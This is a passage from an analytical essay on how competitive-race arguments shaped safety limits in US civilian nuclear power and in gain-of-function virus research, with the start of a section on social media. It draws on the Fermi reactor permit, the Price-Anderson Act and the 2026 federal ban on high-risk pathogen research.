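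Lewis Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, made the most famous promise in September 1954, when he told a meeting of science writers that their children could expect electricity "too cheap to meter". This counts as endorsement, but Strauss was not a reluctant convert, as the hydrogen bomb debate had shown.

His promise went well beyond the evidence. In May 1953 the Commission had released studies by four industrial groups. According to AIP's *Industrial Atomic Power*, all four groups found that no reactor built in the very near future could pay for itself by selling electricity alone. They thought reactors might become economic if the government also bought their plutonium for bombs. Davis (2014), in *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, quotes a March 1954 congressional report that expressed "real confidence" in competitive atomic power within a decade. The report gave the one full-scale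 plant then planned, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, "a poor long-term prospect" of producing cheap power.

### A race for kilowatts

The United States had plenty of coal and oil in 1953, and a presidential commission had warned only that world shortages of fossil fuel might become serious by 1975. Supporters of nuclear power who wanted quick action needed a more pressing reason than the need for electricity, so they pointed to foreign competition.

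Thomas Murray, a wealthy engineer whom Truman had appointed to the Commission, made the argument most forcefully. In October 1953 he warned of a "nuclear power race" in which countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it learned to build nuclear power stations first. TIME's *Atomic Age New Phase* describes a further pressure, which Murray only hinted at, from Belgium and South Africa, which supplied uranium for American bombs and wanted reactor technology in return. Murray feared that the United States might lose the ore if it had no power programme. He also complained that too many people replied "So what?" when they heard about the danger of falling behind.

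Murray showed no sign of reluctance. He attended Mass daily and saw nuclear technology as a divine gift that the United States had a duty to develop to prove capitalism's superiority. Touran quotes him as saying that the atom, so far a shield against "the Barbarians", would become "a God-given instrument" for constructive work. His praise for the technology appeared alongside the rivalry, and nothing suggests that the rivalry produced it.

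Milder versions of the argument were official policy. Under Gordon Dean, Strauss's predecessor as chairman, the Commission had declared in May 1953 that losing the American lead in nuclear power would be "a major setback to the position of this country". Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, add that Eisenhower thought American nuclear knowledge would lose its value because other nations would catch up whatever the United States did, so it made sense to take advantage of it soon. One official called the idea of exporting reactors an "Atomic Marshall Plan".

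Congress debated a full-scale reactor race in 1956. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee and Representative Chet Holifield of California proposed that the government itself build several kinds of reactor. Gore called it a race in which anything short of victory was "a disastrous defeat", and Holifield wanted a crash effort. Strauss opposed them. "We are not engaged in a kilowatt race," he said in a Pittsburgh speech that June, which the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Development of Atom Power* (1956). He argued that a country with abundant fuel should improve its designs before spending heavily on primitive ones.

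The Senate passed the Gore-Holifield bill, but the House killed it by 203 votes to 191, with Democrats from coal states joining the Republicans. Much of the dispute was an older quarrel over whether governments or private companies should sell electricity. Democrats who wanted public power found the Soviet threat useful, while Strauss, who wanted private companies to build the reactors, had reason to play it down.

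### The Fermi reactor

A 1954 law had opened nuclear power to those companies and directed the Commission both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* describes how hard it was to ensure safety without imposing rules that would inhibit the industry's growth. The Commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, told the commissioners in 1955 that the idea was "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible". The division developing reactors controlled the research on their safety, rather than the staff who judged it.

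The first serious test came when a group of companies under Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, proposed a plant on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, to be named after Enrico Fermi, would be a fast breeder, a reactor that makes at least as much new fuel as it burns. Most reactors use water or another material to slow down the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A fast breeder doesn't slow them, and spare neutrons turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which can also serve as fuel. The reactor is cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

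Reactors are safer when rising temperature slows the chain reaction. In the Commission's small experimental breeder in Idaho, heat had sometimes sped it up. On 29 November 1955 scientists there reduced the flow of coolant to study this behaviour. An operator misunderstood a signal and used the slower of two ways to shut the reactor down. The chief scientist hit the fast control, but within two seconds part of the core had melted. Analysts later blamed fuel rods that had bowed in the heat.

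Cisler's company applied for a construction permit less than two months later. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, replied on 6 June 1956 that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to show that the plant could run at that site without danger to the public. The committee wanted proof that the Idaho fault could not recur in the new design. It also wanted studies of whether the containment building would survive a meltdown. Some members also wanted a prototype built at a remote site first. The Commission was planning a larger experimental breeder that could have served as that prototype, but it would not start until 1959 at the earliest, about when Cisler hoped to be running his own plant.

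Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist on the committee and one of its optimists, told the Commission's staff that he was about 95% confident in the committee's judgement on the research needed, while some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50%. He still worried about the lack of a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, and that many could be "matters of apparently trivial detail" that nobody had thought to test.

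Strauss had by then accepted an invitation to the groundbreaking on 8 August. He told a House subcommittee about it on 28 June, while the permit was still undecided, as he tried to show that private industry was moving quickly. The next day Murray read the safety committee's conclusions into the record to support a request for more research money. When Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for the full letter, the Commission would send it only with a request to keep it confidential. It refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

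The Commission's staff recommended a permit on the condition that the company solve the safety problems before it got a licence to operate. Murray opposed this on 1 August, after hearing that the safety committee had not changed its view. Strauss and the other two commissioners taking part approved the permit, and the Commission issued it on 4 August, four days before the ceremony.

The commissioners had a reasonable defence. The company could not load fuel without a second licence, and it had promised many of the tests that the committee wanted. Rogers McCullough, the committee's chairman, told his colleagues that he thought the Commission had not gone against their advice, since it was tying the plant to a larger research programme. But refusing the second licence would become harder as the company spent more. When the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, Justice William O. Douglas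 dissented, writing that by the time of the second licence "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

The vote on the permit suggests that race framing does not by itself make people careless about safety. Murray championed the nuclear power race but wanted to wait, and he voted against the permit. Holifield, who also supported the race, wanted the government to build reactors on isolated sites, which would have protected the public better than a private plant between two cities. Strauss rejected the race but voted for the permit. He had staked his policy on private companies, and this plant was one of his best examples of their progress. Murray and Strauss also detested each other, so a single vote is weak evidence about either man's principles. But the case does suggest that commitment to a programme can erode caution even without pressure from a rival.

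The Fermi reactor started in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted. The engineers had added the piece late in the design as a safety feature. The accident confirmed Brooks's point about trivial details, but the containment held and nobody was hurt, as the engineers had predicted.

### What a bad accident would cost

Power companies had a more practical reason to worry about accidents, because they could not insure against a large one. Insurers formed pools that could offer about $60 million for each plant, although they had never offered another industry more than $15 million. Consolidated Edison was willing to build its reactor near New York but said it would not load the fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem.

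The Commission's staff proposed that the government cover all damage beyond what private insurance covered, without limit, because nobody could calculate a sensible maximum. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee and had run an insurance agency, preferred a ceiling that would not alarm colleagues worried about the budget. His staff director, James Ramey, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and $1 billion.

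Willard Libby, the Commission's one active scientist-member, gave the committee estimates that seemed to support a limit. They soon went out of date.

| When | Reactor's heat output | Deaths in the worst case considered | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1956 | 100,000 kilowatts | 20 to 50 | $50–200 million |
| June 1956 | About 800,000 kilowatts | Not given | $180–900 million |
| March 1957 | 500,000 kilowatts | About 3,000 | $7 billion |
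| 1964–65, unpublished | 3.2 million kilowatts | Up to 45,000 | $17 billion |

The 1957 figures, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeats in a chronology, come from a study called WASH-740. The Atomic Energy Commission asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to prepare it after Anderson requested a fuller analysis. Its damage figure was nearly eight times the highest estimate from nine months earlier, even though it assumed a smaller reactor, so the increase came from the assumptions about weather, population and the escape of radioactive material. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, and his deputy had warned at the start that the study could offer little more than "intelligent guesses" on many points.

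Congress still passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, and kept the $500 million. With private insurance, this made $560 million available, or 8% of the worst-case damage. Congress could vote more money after a disaster but had not promised to. The act helped victims, who might otherwise have had to sue a bankrupt utility, but it helped the companies more by capping what anyone could recover from them.

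Holifield had dissented from an earlier version in 1956. He pointed out that "hardheaded insurance companies" would not take the full risk, and warned that reactors near cities "may blow up, melt down, or leak deadly gas". A company that doesn't bear the full cost of an accident has less reason to pay to prevent one or to build farther from a city.

Congress tightened safety oversight in the same act that removed a financial obstacle to reactors. After the quarrel over the Fermi reactor, Anderson used the act to establish the Atomic Energy Commission's safety committee in law, require it to review every power reactor and publish its advice, and make public hearings compulsory.

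Brookhaven revised its study in 1964 and 1965, when the Price-Anderson Act was coming up for renewal. The Commission hoped that better engineering would lower the damage estimates, but they rose because the new reactors were several times larger and the analysts could not rule out a containment failure. One passage described a possible disaster area the size of Pennsylvania. The Commission told the Joint Committee in general terms that the possible damage was greater than estimated in 1957 and the likelihood still very low. It did not publish the revision until 1973, when outsiders threatened to sue for it.

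The Commission had reason to present the figures carefully, because a worst-case estimate doesn't show how likely the accident is, and a newspaper could easily have reported 45,000 deaths as a forecast. But the Commission had published WASH-740 despite the same problem, and it became unwilling to publish when the estimates got worse.

### The cooling hearings and the end of the double mandate

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms go on decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt within minutes unless emergency pumps refill the core. In the big reactors of the late 1960s, the molten fuel might also have broken through the containment, so these pumps had become the public's main protection.

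In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about nine-tenths of the emergency cooling water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The Commission fairly objected that the apparatus was not much like a real reactor. But no one had tested emergency cooling at full scale either, and utilities were ordering dozens of plants that relied on it.

In June 1971 the Commission issued interim rules that allowed licensing to continue. Companies had to show by calculation that the metal tubes holding the fuel would stay below 2,300°F. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the calculations, and public hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973. Engineers from the Commission's own laboratories testified about their doubts, some of which their managers had not welcomed. The Commission then lowered the limit to 2,200°F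 and tightened the rules for calculating the tubes' temperature.

In 1956 Holifield had warned that a vote for Price-Anderson was a gamble with hundreds of thousands of lives. His position later changed. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and one of the inventors of the water-cooled reactor, had been raising safety concerns, and he recalled Holifield telling him in 1972 that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy.

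In this case, he comes closest to being someone whose enthusiasm wore down his support for a safety limit. He had always wanted nuclear power, so he was not a convert. He may also have learned from fifteen years in which reactors harmed nobody outside their gates, although the reactors that utilities were ordering by 1972 were much larger. By then he had also spent 25 years on the committee that had helped create the industry and was supposed to oversee it.

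Anderson had suggested separating regulation from promotion in 1956. Price and William Mitchell, the Commission's general counsel, opposed the idea, arguing that few people understood reactors and that a separate regulator would struggle to hire those who did or to keep up with the laboratories. David Toll, who studied the question for Congress, found this argument fairly persuasive for a young industry but expected it to weaken as the industry matured. Congress did not separate the two functions until 1974. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), records that the Energy Reorganization Act of that year created the NRC. Research and promotion went to another agency.

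### Were the enthusiasts right?

Nuclear power's advocates were largely right about its safety. According to figures compiled by Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, accidents and air pollution kill about 25 people for each terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and from the evacuation of Fukushima, but it uses a low estimate for Chernobyl. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so counting 20,000 deaths from the two accidents, far more than most estimates, would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.2, still less than a tenth of the rate for gas.

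A one-gigawatt reactor generates nearly 8 terawatt-hours a year. If it replaces average coal power, it prevents about 190 deaths a year, and in 16 years it prevents as many as the worst accident in WASH-740 would have caused. By this estimate, the people who praised nuclear power in the 1950s were praising something valuable, even though it was never too cheap to meter. A regulator who delays reactors for small gains in safety can also cause deaths if utilities burn coal in the meantime.

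Larger tests in Idaho from the late 1970s also supported the enthusiasts, because emergency cooling worked better than the official calculations had assumed. None of this justifies keeping the 1965 study unpublished or telling Weinberg to find other work. The Commission did not know in 1971 how those tests would turn out. The reactors with the good record also had containment buildings and emergency pumps, and were built under rules that critics often had to fight for. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no full containment, and its operators answered to no independent regulator.

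### Reactors for the AI race

American regulation has loosened again since 2024, when Congress told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. On 23 May 2025 President Trump went further, signing four executive orders meant to quadruple nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. Under the orders, the NRC has at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and must reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. In one order, Trump accuses the NRC of guarding Americans against "the most remote risks" without regard for the economic and geopolitical harm this causes.

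Murray would have recognised the geopolitical argument in the orders, which is that 87% of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017 use designs from two foreign countries, meaning Russia and China. The orders also include a reason he could not have had, which is that AI needs electricity. They provide for treating some AI data centres as critical defence facilities. If the United States must beat China in AI, and AI needs reactors, then slow licensing becomes a military weakness. This competitive justification for reactors comes from a different technology, so the case for building them quickly is only as good as the case for developing AI quickly.

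Like Murray's speeches, the orders don't show a shift from reluctance to endorsement, because they express no reluctance about nuclear power. Supporters of the orders have a good point about delay, since only two reactors that the NRC authorised after 1978 had entered commercial operation by the time of the orders. But high construction costs and weak demand for electricity account for much of that, and faster licensing does little to change either.

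Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. In August the Department of Energy chose 11 projects for a programme in which the department, instead of the NRC, authorises test reactors. The department also promotes nuclear power, so for these reactors the double mandate that Congress ended in 1974 has returned. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety rules for the programme and shared them with the companies before the public had seen them.

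The NRC has also sped up. In December 2025 its staff finished the construction permit safety review for a Wyoming plant designed by TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates. The review took about 18 months instead of the 27 first planned. Like the Fermi plant, this is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium, but it has no conventional containment building. TerraPower argues that it doesn't need one, because the sodium is at low pressure and several other barriers hold in the radioactive material, but critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists are unconvinced.

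The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards exists to examine questions like this. One of the May 2025 orders required the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum.

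## Does gain-of-function research fit the pattern?

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin, is uncontroversial. The controversy is about experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Some virologists think these experiments are essential for pandemic preparation, and others think they could start a pandemic. The United States has restricted them repeatedly since 2012, and in July 2026 it banned federal funding for the most dangerous ones.

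Defenders of gain-of-function research did argue from necessity, but the rival they named was usually nature, which might produce the same virus first. They also praised the research from the beginning, so there is little sign that they moved from necessity to enthusiasm. The case is still relevant to safety limits, because nature can't agree to a treaty. When a government justifies a weapon by pointing to an enemy, critics can ask whether it would give the weapon up under a treaty, but they can't ask that of someone who points to nature.

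### From anthrax to bird flu

At first, the rivals were human. In early September 2001 the New York Times reported that the US Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered, to test whether the American vaccine still worked against it. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it could justify such work only as defence. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, and Congress greatly increased spending on biodefence.

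Much of the money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its director, Anthony Fauci, told the Senate in *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) that the institute led NIH research on both defence against bioterrorism and naturally emerging diseases. He said people should therefore expect it to fund some research that others could misuse.

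By then the institute was defending two studies of H5N1 bird flu. About 600 people had confirmed infections between 2003 and 2012, and nearly 60% of them died, although mild cases may have gone unnoticed. Almost all had caught the virus directly from birds. With NIH money, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each created versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu.

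In the dispute that followed, mostly critics raised the threat of terrorism. They used it to argue for restricting the institute's work, which fear of terrorism had helped to fund. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended in December 2011 that journals publish the conclusions but omit details that could help someone repeat the work to do harm. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, also opposed full publication. He wrote in *The fight over flu* (2012) that an H5N1 virus able to spread like pandemic flu would be "an ultimate biological weapon unknown even in science fiction". Defenders replied that a natural pandemic was a far greater threat than bioterrorism, Scientific American reported.

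### Did the argument about nature come later?

The documents only partly support the suspicion that virologists wanted to do interesting experiments and thought of the natural threat only when people objected. Scientific interest did predate the controversy, since Fauci's institute had funded basic research on how flu adapts and spreads "for decades", but fear of natural H5N1 also predated the ferret studies.

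The January 2006 review *H5N1 Outbreaks and Enzootic Influenza* called the outbreaks in Asia a continuing pandemic threat. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that NIH spending on flu research rose from $196 million in 2006 to $261 million in 2007 because of concern about how such viruses adapt to new hosts and spread. An expert panel at Fauci's institute in 2006 and a World Health Organization research agenda in 2009 both gave priority to the kind of question that Fouchier and Kawaoka studied. A journalist who interviewed Kawaoka in 2010, before the controversy, recalled in Scientific American's *Controversial Bird-Flu Research Published* that Kawaoka was already deeply worried about H5N1.

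So the defenders did not invent the argument about nature after the fact. But these are mostly public documents, and people who want grants have good reason to emphasise a threat. The documents don't show whether Kawaoka would have wanted to do the experiment anyway. Fear of the virus and curiosity about it may have been hard to tell apart, because anyone who spends a career studying flu is likely to have both.

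The controversy made the argument more urgent. On 30 December 2011, Fauci, NIH director Francis Collins and their colleague Gary Nabel published "A flu virus risk worth taking" in the Washington Post (text in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012)). They wrote that the laboratory virus did not exist in nature but that something like it might evolve there, and that "much good can come from generating a potentially dangerous virus in the laboratory". In Harvard Magazine's *The Deadliest Virus* (2013), Fouchier argued that if people could make such a virus in a laboratory, it could also arise in nature. Kawaoka went furthest, writing in *Flu transmission work is urgent* (2012) that because the mutations might emerge in nature, "it would be irresponsible not to study" them.

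### A rival that cannot sign a treaty

When the rival is nature, abstaining certainly won't change what it does, since flu viruses in ducks do not respond to research policy.

But the rest of the argument from competitive necessity is weaker here. A Soviet bomb was likely once Soviet physicists were working on one, but nobody knew whether H5N1 would ever spread easily between people. Scientists had found each of the mutations in Fouchier's virus separately in wild viruses, though never together. An American hydrogen bomb might have discouraged a Soviet attack simply by existing, but keeping a dangerous virus in a freezer doesn't make the same virus less likely to evolve in nature. The stored virus protects people only if someone uses what they learned from it to prevent or treat disease.

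Suppose there is a chance p each year that nature produces such a virus, and the research would prevent a fraction b of the resulting deaths. Suppose there is also a chance q each year that the research itself causes an equally deadly pandemic. The research saves lives on balance only if p × b is greater than q. If p is 1% and b is 5%, then q has to be below 0.05%, or one pandemic in 2,000 years of research. A deadlier virus would increase the expected lives saved and the expected lives lost in the same proportion, so it is not enough for defenders to point out how terrible the natural virus would be.

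The calculation also shows why no agreement can remove the necessity. A treaty between laboratories could reduce q but not p. The closest thing to disarmament would be a vaccine against all strains of flu, which Fauci's institute was trying to develop. Until such a vaccine exists, anyone convinced by the argument will find it just as convincing every year.

### Claimed benefits and the risk of an accident

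The December 2011 article claimed three main benefits. Knowing which mutations were dangerous would help health officials recognise a threatening virus in birds, perhaps months earlier than ordinary surveillance would. Manufacturers could start work on a vaccine sooner. And the research might reveal weak points that new drugs could attack. Some flu specialists argued in 2014 that such findings were already helping them choose which bird flu strains to prepare vaccines against.

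Fauci and his colleagues admitted that a virus able to spread between people could arise in ways that laboratory studies had not predicted, and that the ferret virus might behave differently in humans. Early warning helps only if someone tests birds often enough to find the mutations. In the 2009 pandemic, which the article used as an example, the virus spread so fast that manufacturers struggled to make vaccine in time, and more factories would have helped as well as more warning.

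Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, was the most persistent critic. He told Harvard Magazine that a virus like Fouchier's could infect more than a billion people. Even if it killed only 1% of them, 10 million people would die.

In 2014 Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated how likely an escape was. American high-containment laboratories had reported about two accidental infections per thousand laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year). Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an epidemic. This gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year of a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Multiplying the low figures gives 200 expected deaths per laboratory-year, and multiplying the high ones gives 1.4 million. In the example above, where research is worth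 doing if q is below 0.05%, five laboratories at the low estimate would cancel out the benefit, and one at the high estimate would do twice as much harm as good.

Fouchier objected that these accident rates came from laboratories unlike his own, and that the reported infections were few and mostly bacterial. He accounted for his laboratory's extra precautions, such as protective equipment and vaccinated staff, and calculated in 2015 that it would cause less than one pandemic every 33 billion years.

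He had a point about the data, but his own figure is much harder to believe. He multiplied together the risk reductions from each safeguard, which works only if the safeguards fail independently and he has thought of every way they could fail. If there is a 1% chance that he missed something important, and the critics' lowest estimate is right in that case, the risk is about one in a million per laboratory-year. That is still small, but it is over 30,000 times his figure.

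### A moratorium, a pause and a review

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a moratorium on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, while defending their work as safe and important. They paused the work initially for 60 days to allow time for public debate. In March, after seeing revised papers, the biosecurity board reversed its advice, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.

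The moratorium lasted a year. Casadevall and Shenk (2012) record that in the summer the US government proposed continuing it indefinitely, until people agreed on which experiments to do and how to contain them. In *Research on Highly Pathogenic H5N1 Influenza Virus* (2012), Fauci supported extending it until scientists had settled "critical policy questions" about why they should do such experiments. Infection Control Today's *Virus Experts Address the Moratorium on Potentially Hazardous H5N1 Influenza Research* (2012) reports that he still believed the benefits outweighed the risks, but thought researchers had not yet made that case to the public. Less than a year after calling the research a risk worth taking, its chief funder asked for a longer pause, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

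The researchers ended the moratorium in January 2013, when NIH was about to adopt new funding rules. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a series of accidents that US government laboratories admitted to in 2014. The laboratories had shipped live anthrax that should have been dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of the accidents involved viruses that anyone had made more dangerous, but these laboratories should have been among the most careful in the country.

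The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists that included Lipsitch, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks, benefits and safer alternatives. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely and is essential". It added that risk-benefit analyses were hard to do accurately because research often had unanticipated results.

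The benefits of most research can't be known in advance, but this is a weak argument for gain-of-function experiments. Unknown benefits are a good reason to go ahead when the worst outcome is a wasted grant. If millions of people could die, someone has to be able to say what the benefits are. Epstein makes a similar argument, and worries that otherwise the unknown value of knowledge could justify any amount of risk.

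In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, unless an agency head found the work urgently necessary. It also commissioned roughly the study that the critics had asked for. A private contractor, Gryphon Scientific, completed it in April 2016, but found that records of laboratory accidents were too poor to predict reliably how often accidents would cause infections. It therefore mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones, which left critics and supporters of the research without a risk estimate that both had to accept. One letter in NIH's *Compiled Written Public Comments* (2016) warned the biosecurity board that an altered flu virus would spread around the world within months if it escaped.

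NIH's parent department ended its pause in December 2017 and began sending the riskiest proposals to a separate panel. In seven years the panel reviewed four. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another, and rejected the last. Epstein finds the small number surprising, because in a survey 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said that their institutions did research that might create the kind of pathogen the panel was meant to cover. Either the respondents misunderstood the definition of these pathogens or most of the work was escaping review.

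### The missing rule about nature

The 2013 rules had made the argument about nature a condition for funding. NIH could fund an H5N1 experiment of this kind only if the virus "could be produced through a natural evolutionary process". Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the seven conditions. If nature would never produce a virus, then p is close to zero, and the only realistic way for people to catch it is from the laboratory.

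| Rules | Work that needs special review | Condition about nature |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Making H5N1, and later H7N9, bird flu spread through the air between mammals | The virus could evolve naturally |
| 2017 | Turning a pathogen into one likely to spread uncontrollably and cause severe human disease | It is a credible source of a future pandemic |
| 2024 | Similar, but including moderate disease and the weakening of existing immunity | None |
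| 2026 | Anything with the potential to be dangerous gain-of-function research, which itself gets no federal money | None |

The government dropped the condition in May 2024, so a researcher could now argue that a virus was worth making for the knowledge alone, even if nothing like it would ever evolve naturally. This is as close as the case comes to a documented turn to endorsement, because the government no longer required researchers to justify the work by pointing to a natural threat. Epstein cannot explain the deletion, and fears people will suspect that the condition hindered experiments some agency wanted.

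The rest of the 2024 policy makes it unlikely that officials had grown fond of dangerous experiments. It covered more research than the old rules did and removed an exemption for vaccine work. It also kept the requirement that benefits justify the risks, which would be hard to meet for research on a virus with no natural counterpart. The wording that suggests otherwise may just be poor drafting.

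### The rules in late 2026

The pressure for a ban came mostly from outside virology. The COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory that had received NIH money. Epstein concluded in 2025 that no definitive evidence showed whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that required special review.

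President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. It suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that agencies halted 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

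The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for work that is likely to have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, if it could also seriously harm society. A single independent board will review projects that might fall under the ban. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Computer-only research is mostly exempt. The ban does not yet cover privately funded work, and extending it to that work would require further legal authority.

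The old suspension continues until each agency has issued its own guidance and the review system exists. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to write most of that guidance. Later that month, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still listed no such guidance from NIH, and the suspended projects remained on hold.

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition on this research. Many scientists were less pleased, and the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight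 of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy would discourage all research on infectious disease.

Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, thought these could turn out either too lax or too strict. His worry is reasonable because the ban depends on whether research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and officials should, according to a footnote, weigh possible medical benefits against those consequences. How much research is approved could therefore depend heavily on whether a board is sympathetic or nervous. His criticism also shows that not every objection to a safety limit comes from enthusiasm for the technology.

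The ban is unilateral, since it applies whatever other countries do, though in July the US health department asked other countries to join it. A country that stops alone loses less here than in an arms race. If a foreign laboratory finds useful mutations and publishes them, Americans can use the results too. But Americans also share the risk of an accident abroad, so the ban could increase that risk if the work moves to laboratories with weaker precautions.

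### Applying the test

Fauci and Kawaoka meet only part of the three-part test for a turn to endorsement. Both pointed to a rival and faced limits, but they called the research valuable in the same articles where they called it necessary. Neither had earlier said publicly that he wished nobody would do it.

Fouchier comes closer to fitting the pattern. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him telling a flu conference that a "stupid" experiment had succeeded and that this was "very bad news". He also called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By early 2012, with publication of his paper in doubt, he was stressing that the danger was limited. Scientific American's *The Risks and Benefits of Mutant Flu Studies* reports his clarification that the virus did not yet spread like pandemic flu, and that ferrets did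 not die when they caught it through the air. In *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, Cohen (2012) describes him and Fauci urging a Washington meeting to rethink the threat.

He changed how dangerous he said the virus was, but he did not go from reluctance to praise. He had a strong interest at the time in making the virus sound less dangerous. The change was also a correction based on data, and 12 of the 18 board members who voted on his paper were satisfied. When he called the experiment "stupid", he may have meant that it was crude, not that he regretted it.

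Mutual restraint with nature is impossible, so nobody can see how these researchers would respond to an offer of it. A substitute is research where nature is not a rival, such as work towards mirror organisms. These would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. They could be extremely dangerous, because immune systems might fail to recognise them, and nature shows no sign of producing any. In 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror life, warned about the risks of making it. The 2026 policy also denies federal money for mirror organisms.

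## Does social media fit the pattern?

The companies that built social media mostly praised the technology first and cited rivals later, which is the reverse of the expected order. Organisations that adopted the platforms reluctantly are better candidates for the pattern. In one well-documented example, many news publishers joined Facebook's services partly because they feared losing readers to competitors, but few came to praise the arrangement and a good number left.

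### Mission first, rivals later

Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004, when other social networks already existed. When the company sold shares to the public in 2012, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that he had built it to make the world more open and connected. He did not present it as a reluctant answer to the other networks, though a letter to investors is a sales document. Around the same time, the company warned employees in a red handbook, "If we don't create the thing that kills Facebook, someone else will." So the company was already using the argument from competitive necessity internally, but for products that its staff were keen to build anyway.

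Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, wrote the most extreme endorsement in an internal memo of 18 June 2016 called "The Ugly". According to the full text in The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018), he granted that connecting people might lead to a death through bullying or help terrorists coordinate an attack. He still called anything that connected more people more often "*de facto* good", and concluded that "all the work we do in growth is justified", including questionable ways of importing users' contacts.

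Bosworth mentions competition only towards the end, where he writes that the products everyone uses win, rather than the best ones. By then he has already called growth good in itself.

When the memo leaked in March 2018, Bosworth said he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it and had wanted to provoke a debate. Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had disagreed with it strongly. Both had good reason to disown it, because the company was in the middle of a crisis over Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had obtained the data of tens of millions of users (Ortutay, 2018, *Facebook exec disavows his own his provocative memo*). But a former employee told BuzzFeed that the memo was one of Bosworth's least popular posts. The memo is therefore weak evidence of what Facebook's leaders believed.

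### Copying Snapchat and citing China

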